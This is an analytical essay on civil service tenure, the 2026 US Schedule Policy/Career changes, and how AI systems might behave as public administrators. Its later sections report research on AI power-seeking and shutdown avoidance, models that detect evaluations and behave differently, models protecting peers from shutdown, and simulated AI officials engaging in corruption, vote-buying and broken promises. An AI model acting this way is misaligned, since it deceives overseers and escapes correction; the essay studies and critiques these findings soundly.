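Defenders of tenure reply that officials sometimes ought to oppose the people they work for. A minister may tell an inspector to suppress a report on a donor's factory, or a statistician to delay bad unemployment figures until after an election. An official whom the minister can dismiss at will may obey to keep her job, but one with tenure can refuse and tell parliament what happened. Charron and colleagues' account of public contracts relies on the same idea.

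Tenure may also give officials a reason to become competent. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty model officials who decide whether to spend years learning a subject that has little value outside government. An official who cares about pesticide safety will study it only if she expects to have some influence over policy and to stay long enough to use what she learns. If every election might end her career, she would do better to learn something that private employers want.

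But the same protection covers an official who ignores a lawful order because she dislikes the policy or the extra work. Tenure lets an inspector refuse to bury a report, but also lets her spend two years on a review the minister wanted in six months. An appeals board can sometimes tell principled refusal from obstruction in the cases it hears, but much obstruction looks like careful work.

International evidence suggests that how a government recruits matters more for corruption than whether it offers tenure. *The Merit of Meritocratization* (Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell, 2012) compared 52 countries and found less corruption in those that recruited officials on merit, even after adjusting for other explanations. Job security and competitive salaries made no significant difference. These comparisons rely on experts' judgments of whole countries and could easily miss a real effect, but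 they do weaken the claim that tenure is essential to honest government. They are less informative about a country that keeps merit recruitment for now but makes it easier for politicians to dismiss officials.

### Schedule Policy/Career

The United States is now making that change for some of its most senior career officials. The president can dismiss the federal government's 4,000 or so political appointees at any time, but until recently managers could dismiss its other employees, who number about 2 million, only for reasons such as poor performance or misconduct. In June 2026, President Donald Trump moved about 8,000 career posts into a category whose holders the government can dismiss without giving a reason, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

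The category, Schedule Policy/Career, revives Schedule F, which Trump created in October 2020 and President Joe Biden abolished before any agency had used it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the federal civil service, issued the rule for the new version in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. The June order covered about 8,000. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* lists agency deputies, programme managers, writers of regulations, and lawyers who help set policy among those affected. Officials told reporters that 97 percent of the posts were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Agencies had one week to reclassify them, according to Wagner's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026).

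The administration argues that an elected president cannot carry out the policies people voted for if permanent officials obstruct him, an argument Weber would have recognised. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wrote in a post that most civil servants apply the law faithfully but that some "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies because they expect no consequences (quoted in FedScoop, *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*). The rule also cites managers who find it very hard to remove people for misconduct or poor work (Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*).

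Kupor says the government will not test officials' loyalty, and the order forbids hiring or dismissing people for their party affiliation. Agencies will fill the posts as before. As written, the order keeps the practice of selecting officials for competence and removes only the protection that came with it.

Opponents doubt that one can last without the other. A president who can dismiss an official without giving a reason can dismiss her for a forbidden reason without disclosing it. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that promotes better government, told FedScoop that the administration could replace experts with political supporters. FedScoop also quotes the president of the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest federal employees' union, who expects workers to stop reporting fraud and waste for fear of losing their jobs.

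According to its text, the rule protects whistleblowers, but it changes who hears their complaints. *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an employee in the new category who suffers retaliation can no longer go to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates such cases. She must complain to her own agency, where the official who decides may answer to the person she has accused. This is a serious weakness whatever one thinks of the rest of the policy, because a government could make senior officials easier to dismiss and still let someone outside the agency investigate retaliation.

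Earlier reforms give each side some support. The post office worked better when elections stopped driving out experienced staff, but it employed letter carriers, and few people voted for a president in order to change their work. The new category covers people who influence policy, and an elected leader has a stronger claim to their obedience. On the other hand, Moreira and Pérez's evidence suggests that the managers whom the Pendleton Act left under political control may have held the customs service back. Xu told the American Economic Association that a president's control over staff is a "double-edged sword", since politicians need it to carry out their plans but can also abuse it for private political gain.

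A separate dispute over hiring gives some reason to doubt that politics will stay out of recruitment. In 2025 the government began asking applicants for federal jobs to name one or two of the president's executive orders or policies and explain how they would help carry them out. More than 70,000 job advertisements included the question, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. One employee swore that she was afraid an honest answer would hurt her chances. The question may not have helped the government find loyal officials, since an applicant who disliked the president's policies could write the same essay as one who admired them. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the question probably violated freedom of speech and blocked it. OPM then replaced it, according to AFGE.

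AFGE was among the unions that brought that case, and it has filed more than a dozen other lawsuits over federal jobs, contracts and agencies since January 2025. It says these may have saved hundreds of thousands of jobs. The union's members gain from the protections it defends even where the public does not, which is a reason to check its claims. But an order can be unlawful even if the official who refused it also wanted to keep her job.

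Unions and other groups have also sued over Schedule Policy/Career itself, arguing that only Congress can remove protections it created. Judges in Washington and Maryland paused the earliest cases until the final rule appeared, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Rule Over Federal Worker Firings Exhumes Lawsuits* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* still listed one of those cases as open in late July 2026.

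Other cases could matter even more. The administration has dismissed hundreds of officials outside the new category by relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted this argument in the case of two immigration judges, holding that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove them, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The judges appealed, and the full bench of a federal appeals court agreed to hear the case that autumn. But in October Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that such dismissals violated civil service law, as Wagner reported. In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge, according to Wagner.

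If the Supreme Court accepts the administration's broadest argument, a later president could still choose to protect career officials, but Congress could not require presidents to do so. An official deciding whether to spend twenty years in a specialised post would then have to guess how each future president would treat her.

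## Which of these pressures would act on AI administrators?

AI systems already do a good deal of official work, mostly under people who make the final decisions. The US government's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists more than 1,700 uses, and agencies marked over 200 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. For example, when immigration officers decide how closely to monitor someone, they consult a score that estimates how likely that person is to abscond. The inventory counts projects rather than decisions, so a note-taking tool for a dozen staff and a model that scores millions of people would each count once. It also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

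Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. Its legal powers were much smaller than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the director of the state agency that had developed Diella and for her deputy, while prosecutors investigated whether the two had rigged public tenders. The allegations did not concern the software.

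The people around an AI administrator can therefore have their own reasons to misuse it. Whether the system itself would distort decisions depends on how many of the pressures on human officials also apply to it.

### Pay, family and career

Most of the pressures that led a Qing magistrate to overcharge farmers would not act on an AI administrator. It draws no salary, has no debts or children's schooling to pay for, and owes its superiors no presents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises serious concerns about AI in government, but it accepts that AI systems under successful control would not engage in corruption or build up independent power.

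The same lack of private interests takes away the usual means of discipline. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that governments control officials through things people care about, such as promotion, their families' security and staying out of prison. A developer can build a system that responds to rewards and penalties, but its operator or an intruder can just as easily remove that response. Deleting a faulty program stops it but doesn't deter the next one. Schmitz and Bryson argue that calling this punishment makes little more sense than swatting flies to hold them responsible.

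The economic theory of delegation relies on rewards. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether his worker is making an effort. If he pays a flat wage, the worker idles and the owner can expect $1,000. If he promises $100 whenever the worker finds gold, the worker makes the effort and the owner can expect about $1,433. The scheme works because the worker wants the $100. Rauba and colleagues recommend similar incentives for AI agents but do not say what would replace the money. They also suggest limiting what an agent can do, which does not depend on the agent wanting anything.

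An AI administrator can still serve somebody's financial interest. Schmitz and Bryson warn that systems may favour the companies that provide them. If an AI system that advises on computer purchases keeps recommending its developer's products, an outside firm gains, much as the Texas railroads did from the limits on trucks.

### More money for any goal

Niskanen's public-spirited official asks for a larger budget only because she wants to do more of her bureau's work, and an AI administrator could ask for one for the same reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to gather resources and keep itself running, since it can achieve little without money or once it is switched off. These are called instrumental goals because they help the planner reach some other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom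 developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A machine might have to turn either left, which leads only to shutdown, or right, which lets it choose later among three other outcomes. If we give the four outcomes values at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, the best one is there 99 times out of 100. A machine that always chose the best outcome would therefore avoid shutdown under most goals, even though nobody had told it to survive.

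An AI administrator that planned this way would fit Niskanen's 1968 model better than most human officials do. It would have no use for idle assistants or lavish offices, so it would spend its whole budget on output. In Niskanen's example, it would produce 166.7 units without waste, but the public would still lose from the oversupply.

A government could try to prevent this by telling the system to maximize value minus cost. The system would then stop at 83.3 units, where the last unit is worth exactly what it adds to the cost. But someone would first have to put a value on every unit. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that much government work involves aims that nobody can measure on a single scale. Its example is the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed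 immediate help. A program cannot determine the right weights for such aims, so officials would have to choose the weights it applies.

Critics doubt that the argument about instrumental goals applies to existing AI systems. Turner's theorem covers machines that always choose the best action and whose goals are spread more or less at random. Developers train imperfect systems on examples and human feedback, and they do not pick goals at random. Turner later warned against using the theorem to predict how such systems will behave. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that random goals would bias a planner towards options that leave it more choices later, but not strongly enough to make a dangerous pursuit of power likely.

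The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that large language models, the systems behind most current AI assistants, are statistical models of text, not optimizers, although developers use an optimizer to adjust them during training. The essay cites research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. If so, an AI administrator's errors would not consistently favour a bigger budget, and the problem would be incompetence instead of capture.

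The strength of this pressure probably depends on how far ahead a system plans and what its job allows it to do. A program that only sorts applications by date can't ask for money, but a system that drafts its ministry's budget request, hires contractors and works for weeks without interruption has many ways to do so. Simulations that give AI agents such powers are a better test of this pressure than the theorem.

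### What the supervisor cannot see

An AI administrator would know things its supervisor did not. Rauba and colleagues study systems in which one AI agent divides a task among others and combines their answers. Each agent reads material the supervisor has not seen, and the agent's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. The supervisor may also see no reasoning behind an answer, or see an explanation that does not match how the model reached it.

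Human supervisors also run out of time. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day, and a person needs ten minutes to check one. Twenty reviewers working seven hours each can check 840 claims, or about 8 percent. Longer tasks are harder to check, and delegating one saves no time if checking the work takes longer than doing it. In January 2026 Rauba and colleagues wrote that AI models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about half an hour a year earlier. By May the research organisation METR reported at least 16 hours for one model, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

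An AI supervisor would have more time, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and language models tend to miss details in long documents.

In other ways an AI system is much easier to inspect than a human official. An auditor with a copy of the system and its records can run the same case 1,000 times, changing only the claimant's name or district, and see whether the decision changes. Chinese emperors could not test their officials this way, because a magistrate rehearing a case would remember the first hearing.

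Schmitz and Bryson argue that a supervisor does not need to understand what happens inside the model, just as a manager does not need to understand a clerk's brain. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, a person can check by reading both. They think such checks will remain possible as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. This is too optimistic about cases in which only the system has processed the facts. If a letter refuses a claim because of the claimant's employment record, an auditor cannot tell from the letter, however clear it is, whether the system used the right person's record. To check that, the auditor needs the record and time to read it.

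Rerunning a case also requires access to the model. Suppliers often run models on their own computers and hide how the models work, and a supplier may have replaced the version that made last year's decisions. Schmitz and Bryson reply that a government can demand records and access when it buys a system. This is sensible, but a supplier with few competitors may refuse.

Rauba and colleagues object that complete inspection would take too much effort. If supervisors could watch everything effortlessly, they would have little reason to delegate. But they also accept that an information advantage does no harm when the agent shares the supervisor's aims. Of all the pressures on human officials, this advantage carries over most clearly to AI administrators, but it matters only if there is something to conceal. That could be an AI system's pursuit of more resources, if it had any such aim, but it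 could equally be honest mistakes or a supplier's influence.

### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

Developers compare AI systems with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) report in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that the best score on a benchmark of competition mathematics rose from 6.9 percent in 2021 to 84.3 percent in 2023. Like a civil service examination, such a test measures ability, but a model that answers every question about tax law correctly might still treat two similar taxpayers differently.

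AI systems do not apply for office, so a government need not worry that the chance of bribes will attract dishonest ones, as it may have attracted dishonest students in Bangalore to government jobs. But companies compete to sell these systems to governments, and a company knows more about its product's faults than the ministry that buys it. The problem of adverse selection therefore moves from choosing officials to choosing suppliers.

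Developers also test a model's conduct. They can repeatedly give it the chance to exceed its instructions and record what it does, whereas China's examiners could only read what a candidate wrote about loyalty.

A test of conduct is useful only if the candidate behaves the same way afterwards. The dice game would not have met this condition if a job had depended on the result. Rauba and colleagues cite research in which models tried to detect whether they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. They call it adverse selection when a system behaves well until its release and differently once people trust it.

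Mistakes in selection also matter more when every office uses the same system. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an AI administrator, ten of which would misuse their powers, and the tests catch eight of the ten. Two of the remaining 92 are bad, or about 2 percent. If a government recruited 10,000 people and the same share were bad, it would get a little over 200 bad officials, and their colleagues might expose them. If it installed one of the remaining versions in all 10,000 offices, it would probably get no bad administrators, but there would be about a 2 percent chance that all 10,000 were bad.

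Schmitz and Bryson also worry that using a single AI model everywhere could remove much of the variety in officials' moral outlooks. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that this variety makes a public service more stable, because the different outlooks correct one another and make it more likely that somebody will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. They do not think that giving copies of the model different personalities would restore this variety, because an operator could change those personalities at any time.

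### Favouring other machines

Weber's officials defended their common standing because they had the same training and way of life. Copies of an AI model have identical training, and models show some preference for writing like their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models grading summaries gave higher marks to their own, even when people judged the quality equal. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

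A model's preference for its own writing could matter whenever an AI administrator compares written applications. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If 20 out of 100 candidates who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 out of 100 who used the model would be.

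An evaluator can prefer familiar writing without being loyal to whoever produced it. A Chinese examiner who liked essays in the style of his own teacher might have given marks similar to a loyal examiner's without meaning to help anyone. If an AI administrator prefers one model's writing, the candidates who use that model gain, and perhaps so does the company that sells it, but the model itself gains nothing obvious.

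*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports behavior closer to group loyalty. Leading AI models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown without being told to. If models behave like this in government, it would be risky to rely on one AI system to report another's misconduct. Niskanen wanted rival bureaus to expose one another's costs, and Chinese emperors relied on censors to impeach other officials. Both methods fail if the rivals cover for each other. Using systems from different developers might help, but the finding suggests that a government should test this first.

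### A state that needs fewer people

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and Weber thought this made trained officials hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same need protects the public. States depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of a country's work and their profits supplied most of its taxes, its government could become similarly independent of its people.

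Citizens might at first welcome the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could reduce petty corruption, increase tax revenue and make public services more efficient. But ministers might come to rely on advice they could not assess, and protesters might face a security force that never hesitated. On this argument, replacing self-interested officials with obedient machines would reduce capture by officeholders but leave the public more exposed to whoever gave the machines their orders.

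Bullock and colleagues warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of decision, could upset the balance of power between state and society. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where neither overwhelms the other. AGI could make the state powerful enough to watch and control everyone, or give companies and other private groups so much power that the state loses its authority. Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

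The Knight First Amendment Institute essay disputes their picture of what officials do. It quotes them on the possibility of a "single, vast, AGI system" that could complete all the tasks of government, and replies that offices do much of their coordination by adjusting to one another without orders from the top, and that local staff often know when a general rule will not work. It also questions whether AI will let dictators see everything. A regime that punishes dissent teaches people to hide it, so a system would have fewer examples from which to learn to predict unrest.

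Bullock and colleagues describe a case in which AI still needed capable staff. A government used a model to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. But the tax department followed up late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

A government could also find AI systems as hard to replace as Weber's officials. If a ministry dismisses its caseworkers, five years later nobody there may know how to decide a claim without the software. But a group that others depend on gains power only if it can threaten to stop work, so this dependence does not by itself give the software power. The company supplying the software can make that threat. Schmitz and Bryson warn that somebody could use a government's dependence on a system to blackmail it or hold it to ransom. Even a friendly supplier may go bankrupt or lose interest in the product.

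### The officials behind the machine

All these comparisons treat an AI administrator as a kind of official. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject this premise in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which builds on their article, calls it a category error to think of large models as on their way to becoming agents with their own motives. People often speak of markets, too, as though they had intentions. On this view, a language model is a compressed summary of what many people have written, and it belongs with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use knowledge that no single person could hold.

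Any summary leaves something out, and the omissions can benefit one group at another's expense. The essay gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where the grain trade used a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and keep the profit. Farmers believed the owners were stealing from them but found it hard to explain how, because the grades seemed technical. People an AI system labels high-risk or low-priority could have the same difficulty.

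Human officials would have many chances to exploit such a system. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate them. If Beijing relied on AI-written reports instead, local officials could order their staff to fill the files with flattering documents for the system to summarise. The essay also describes AI advisers that explain how a general policy applies to a particular case. Because the answers can change with the wording of the question, an official could keep rephrasing it until the adviser approved what he already wanted to do.

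Schmitz and Bryson also want responsibility to stay with people, but for a different reason. They accept that modern AI systems are more than ordinary tools, since some can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. But nobody can reliably deter these systems, so making them responsible would leave nobody answerable. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement that hides responsibility in this way an "ethics sink". An official who tells a claimant that the computer made the decision is using one. It would also be unjust to blame a clerk who had no real power to check or overrule the system.

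They propose that governments keep a clear line of human responsibility for every decision that involves AI, make sure that people can check the output, and use AI only where it weakens neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability of government. They also observe that automation tends to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few system designers and data analysts. A corrupt designer could sell a rule that applies to the whole country, while a corrupt clerk can sell only the decisions on his own desk. The Albanian investigation illustrates that the people who run government software can have such opportunities.

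The view that AI is not a self-interested agent fits the systems in the federal inventory well. People can explain the effects of an immigration risk score without assuming that it has desires. But the view is less reassuring about systems that plan and act for long periods. Capture by officeholders does not require intent, and a system that steadily steered decisions towards its own continued use could do similar damage whether or not it had desires. Rauba and colleagues defend treating AI agents as though they pursued goals by arguing that economists make the same simplification about people. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what the agents do, which researchers can test without settling whether machines have minds.

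Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, leave the self-interest with the human director and ask what he would do with AI. In slightly simplified notation, their director tries to maximize

U = B(L + H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

Here L is the number of routine staff, H the number of experts and A the amount of AI. B is the benefit the director gets from running a larger organization, which grows more slowly as the organization gets bigger. Q is the service the agency provides, α is how much the director cares about that service, and C is the cost. P(A) is the political trouble that AI causes the director, such as bad publicity or questions from legislators.

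The most revealing term is θ, which measures how much AI counts towards the size of the agency when its director asks for money. Suppose he has 60 clerks and 40 experts, and 20 units of AI could replace 20 clerks. If θ is zero, his agency shrinks from 100 to 80 to those who set its budget, so he has a reason to resist the AI. If θ is one, the agency still counts as 100. If θ is 1.5, perhaps because politicians are impressed by new technology, it counts as 110, so he may buy AI that barely improves the service.

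In the model, AI can replace clerks but makes experts more productive, so a director who is free to choose employs fewer clerks and more experts. If job protection stops him from cutting clerks, he may still add AI and experts, which makes the agency grow. The senior officials Dunleavy described would also welcome more experts, because they liked able colleagues and policy work. Politicians can limit these changes by capping how much AI the agency uses. They allow AI only when they expect to gain more support from better services than they lose from costs, job changes and organised opposition, and they may delay it before an election.

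Pieroni and Rossello Roig stress that job protection can be useful, because experienced staff can catch errors while AI is still unreliable. In their model, a budget-maximizing director could use AI to his own advantage, but this assumes he wants a larger organization, and the surveys of American officials give only mixed support for that assumption.

They also examine employment in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. They give each occupation a fixed score for how far AI could perform or assist with its tasks, then average the scores across an agency's staff. When an agency's average exposure rose by 0.10, the share of routine jobs typically fell by about 2 percentage points and the share of expert jobs rose by about as much.

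These figures measure exposure to AI, not its use, as Pieroni and Rossello Roig say. Because the scores never change, an agency's average can change only when its mix of staff does. Suppose an agency has 50 clerks with a score of 0.2 and 50 lawyers with a score of 0.8, for an average of 0.50. If ten clerks retire and the agency hires ten lawyers, the average rises to 0.56 and the share of routine jobs falls by 10 percentage points. The same changes could occur in an agency that had never bought any AI, so the data cannot show whether AI caused the change in staff, or whether directors used it to win larger budgets.

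## What do AI agents do when experiments put them in office?

In 2026 several groups of researchers gave AI agents posts in simulations, with power over money or other agents, and recorded how they used it. Nobody lost real money, but the researchers could see how the agents behaved in office, which employment figures cannot show.

### Governments made of AI agents

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) built governments out of AI agents. Each agent played one institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own goals, powers and limits. At every step, an agent read about recent events and wrote what it would do next. A separate program, the "game master", passed messages between agents and decided what followed from their actions. It was not instructed to introduce corruption.

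The governments followed three templates. The "communist" template had 21 agents and concentrated power in a general secretary, a Politburo and a central planning authority. The "socialist" one had 23, including an elected prime minister, a parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council. The "US federal" one had 28, divided among separate branches. The scenarios are stylised, and the results do not measure real countries.

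Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. It scored each from 0 to 5 for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and institutional harm, and combined the scores into a weighted average. A run counted as "core corruption" if at least one segment averaged 3 or more, the judge's confidence was at least 70 out of 100, and the conduct fell into one of eight categories, such as bribery, theft or favouritism. The table gives the percentage of runs that met this standard. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, whose sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

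| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.0 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 90.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly every time. Their table supports this only weakly. Structure makes the larger difference when only GPT-5 mini and Claude are included, with averages for the three government templates ranging from 15 to 51 percent, while the two models average 49 and 23 percent. But the choice of model makes the larger difference once the two smallest Qwen models are added. The template averages then range from 40 to 61 percent, and the model averages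 from 23 to 80 percent.

GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist template and Claude under the federal one, so which of those two structures is safer depends on the model running it. The socialist template looks safer. Across all six models, 34 of its 60 runs (57%) showed core corruption, compared with 87 of 120 (73%) under the other two templates. But the templates differ in their institutions, economies and number of agents, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped.

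Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5 mini is 35 to 97 percent under the communist template and 7 to 65 percent under the socialist one. Claude had no cases in ten runs under the socialist template, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent.

The scoring may exaggerate corruption, because a single flagged segment can make a whole run count as corrupt. If the 28,112 segments came evenly from the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156. A judge that wrongly flagged one segment in 200 would then mark about 54 percent of corruption-free runs as corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared the judge with human readers on 200 segments. The humans agreed with 82 percent of the judge's flags, and the judge caught 74 percent of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly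 too low. That is reasonable for segments, but one false alarm is enough to misclassify a whole run, while a judge that misses one corrupt segment can still catch another in the same run. The confidence and severity thresholds should remove some false alarms, though Vedanta and Kumaraguru report no human check of whole runs.

It is also unclear whether the judge found corruption by the agents themselves or corruption they were only describing. One of the paper's examples of bribery is a passage about fuel smugglers who bribe transport officers. An agent playing an interior ministry is doing its job when it reports such smugglers, so a transcript can contain plenty of corruption even if no agent abused its own office.

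Vedanta and Kumaraguru attribute the 4-billion-parameter model's uniform failure to its capability, arguing that a capable enough model overwhelms any structure. If so, the 9-billion model should have done at least as badly, but severe corruption appeared in 50 percent of its socialist runs, compared with 100 percent of the smaller model's. GPT-5 mini and Claude, which are almost certainly more capable than either, did much better. The 4-billion model may instead have followed its instructions badly or written more lurid stories.

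The paper also claims that light safeguards reduce corruption in some settings. One safeguard was a charter instructing agents to disclose conflicts of interest and not to take bribes or collude. But the paper doesn't compare results with and without the charter, and its table of planned comparisons marks this one as not run.

### Paying the manager

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied a smaller institution with clearer rules. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to give to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. An agent that gives c tokens therefore earns

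(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total given by all five) / 5

Each token an agent gives returns 0.32 tokens (1.6/5) to each of the five agents, including the giver. If all five give their 20 tokens, each ends the round with 32. If one keeps its 20 while the others give theirs, it ends with 45.6 and the others end with 25.6 each. An agent therefore earns the most by giving nothing, although all five earn more if they all give than if none do.

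In most versions, one agent is the manager. It sees what each agent gave, while the workers see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from another agent, and each token spent on a reward gives another agent three. In the elected version, the group votes for a manager every five rounds, and candidates can send private messages to voters.

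The manager's office was useful because agents gave more often when someone held it. Copies of Grok 3 gave something in every turn with a manager, compared with 16 percent of turns without one. Copies of Qwen Plus gave in 56 to 76 percent of turns with a manager and never gave without one.

Seyedin and colleagues then paid the officeholder a salary of 5 tokens a round and counted private messages that offered a deal. The table gives the number of these messages per 100 agent-rounds (one full game of 20 rounds with five agents).

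| Model | No salary | 5-token salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

In this game, the salary made the office worth more to whoever could win an election, which gave the agents a reason to bargain for votes. Weber thought a fixed salary removed a temptation, but his official does not need votes to get his post. The result may therefore apply more to elected managers than to officials chosen by examination.

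It is unclear how many of these deals were corrupt. In one message that the researchers classified as a deal offer, Claude promised to reward agents that cooperated and asked for a vote, which is an ordinary campaign promise. In another, Qwen offered to give 10 tokens if the other agent did the same. That message did not mention votes and seems to belong in the paper's separate category for coordination. Nobody has checked the categories against human judgment, and Seyedin and colleagues accept that governance and corruption are hard to tell apart here.

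Counting how often rewards followed votes instead of contributions would measure capture much better than counting messages. Suppose a manager spends 5 tokens to give a supporter 15. If the supporter gave all its tokens to the pool, the reward encourages giving, which is the purpose of the office. If the supporter gave nothing, the manager has used its powers to stay in office. Many offers may have had little effect on how managers used their powers, since the parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Voters broke 39 percent and managers 33 percent.

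Elections hardly ever removed a manager. Groups of a single model held 27 elections and never replaced the manager, while mixed groups replaced the manager in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues explain that challengers split the opposition vote, so an incumbent with two votes could beat three rivals with one each. This resembles the entrenched leadership that Michels described, but copies of the same model give voters little to choose between. An agent doing well under one copy has no obvious reason to prefer another, unless it wants the manager's salary for itself. A stronger test would install a manager that punished at random and see whether the group voted it out.

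Secrecy seemed to make some models less honest. When the game stopped showing agents who had punished whom, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok went from never breaking their public promises to breaking 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of them. The manager could still see every contribution, so Seyedin and colleagues' description of this as cheating when no one is watching is not quite accurate.

These differences are small, and the paper reports averages from two to five trials without estimating how much results varied. Two of its experiments happened to include the same condition, with five copies of one model, no manager and no communication. Gemini gave something in 96 percent of its turns in one experiment and 55.5 percent in the other, while DeepSeek did so in 64 and 97 percent, respectively. If results can vary this much by chance, Claude's rise from 20.0 to 23.8 deals means very little. Qwen's increase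 is more striking, but it also needs to be replicated.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

The information advantage central to Niskanen's model is easiest to study in a market where the seller decides what the buyer needs, as a mechanic or a doctor often does. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a serious one, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer.

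Sellers announce a price for each treatment in advance. In single-round games, sellers without a stated objective set average prices of about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an honest seller who treats a serious problem charges 8, spends 6 and earns 2, and the buyer also gains 2. A dishonest seller gives the cheap treatment but still charges 8, which earns the seller 6 and leaves the buyer with the problem.

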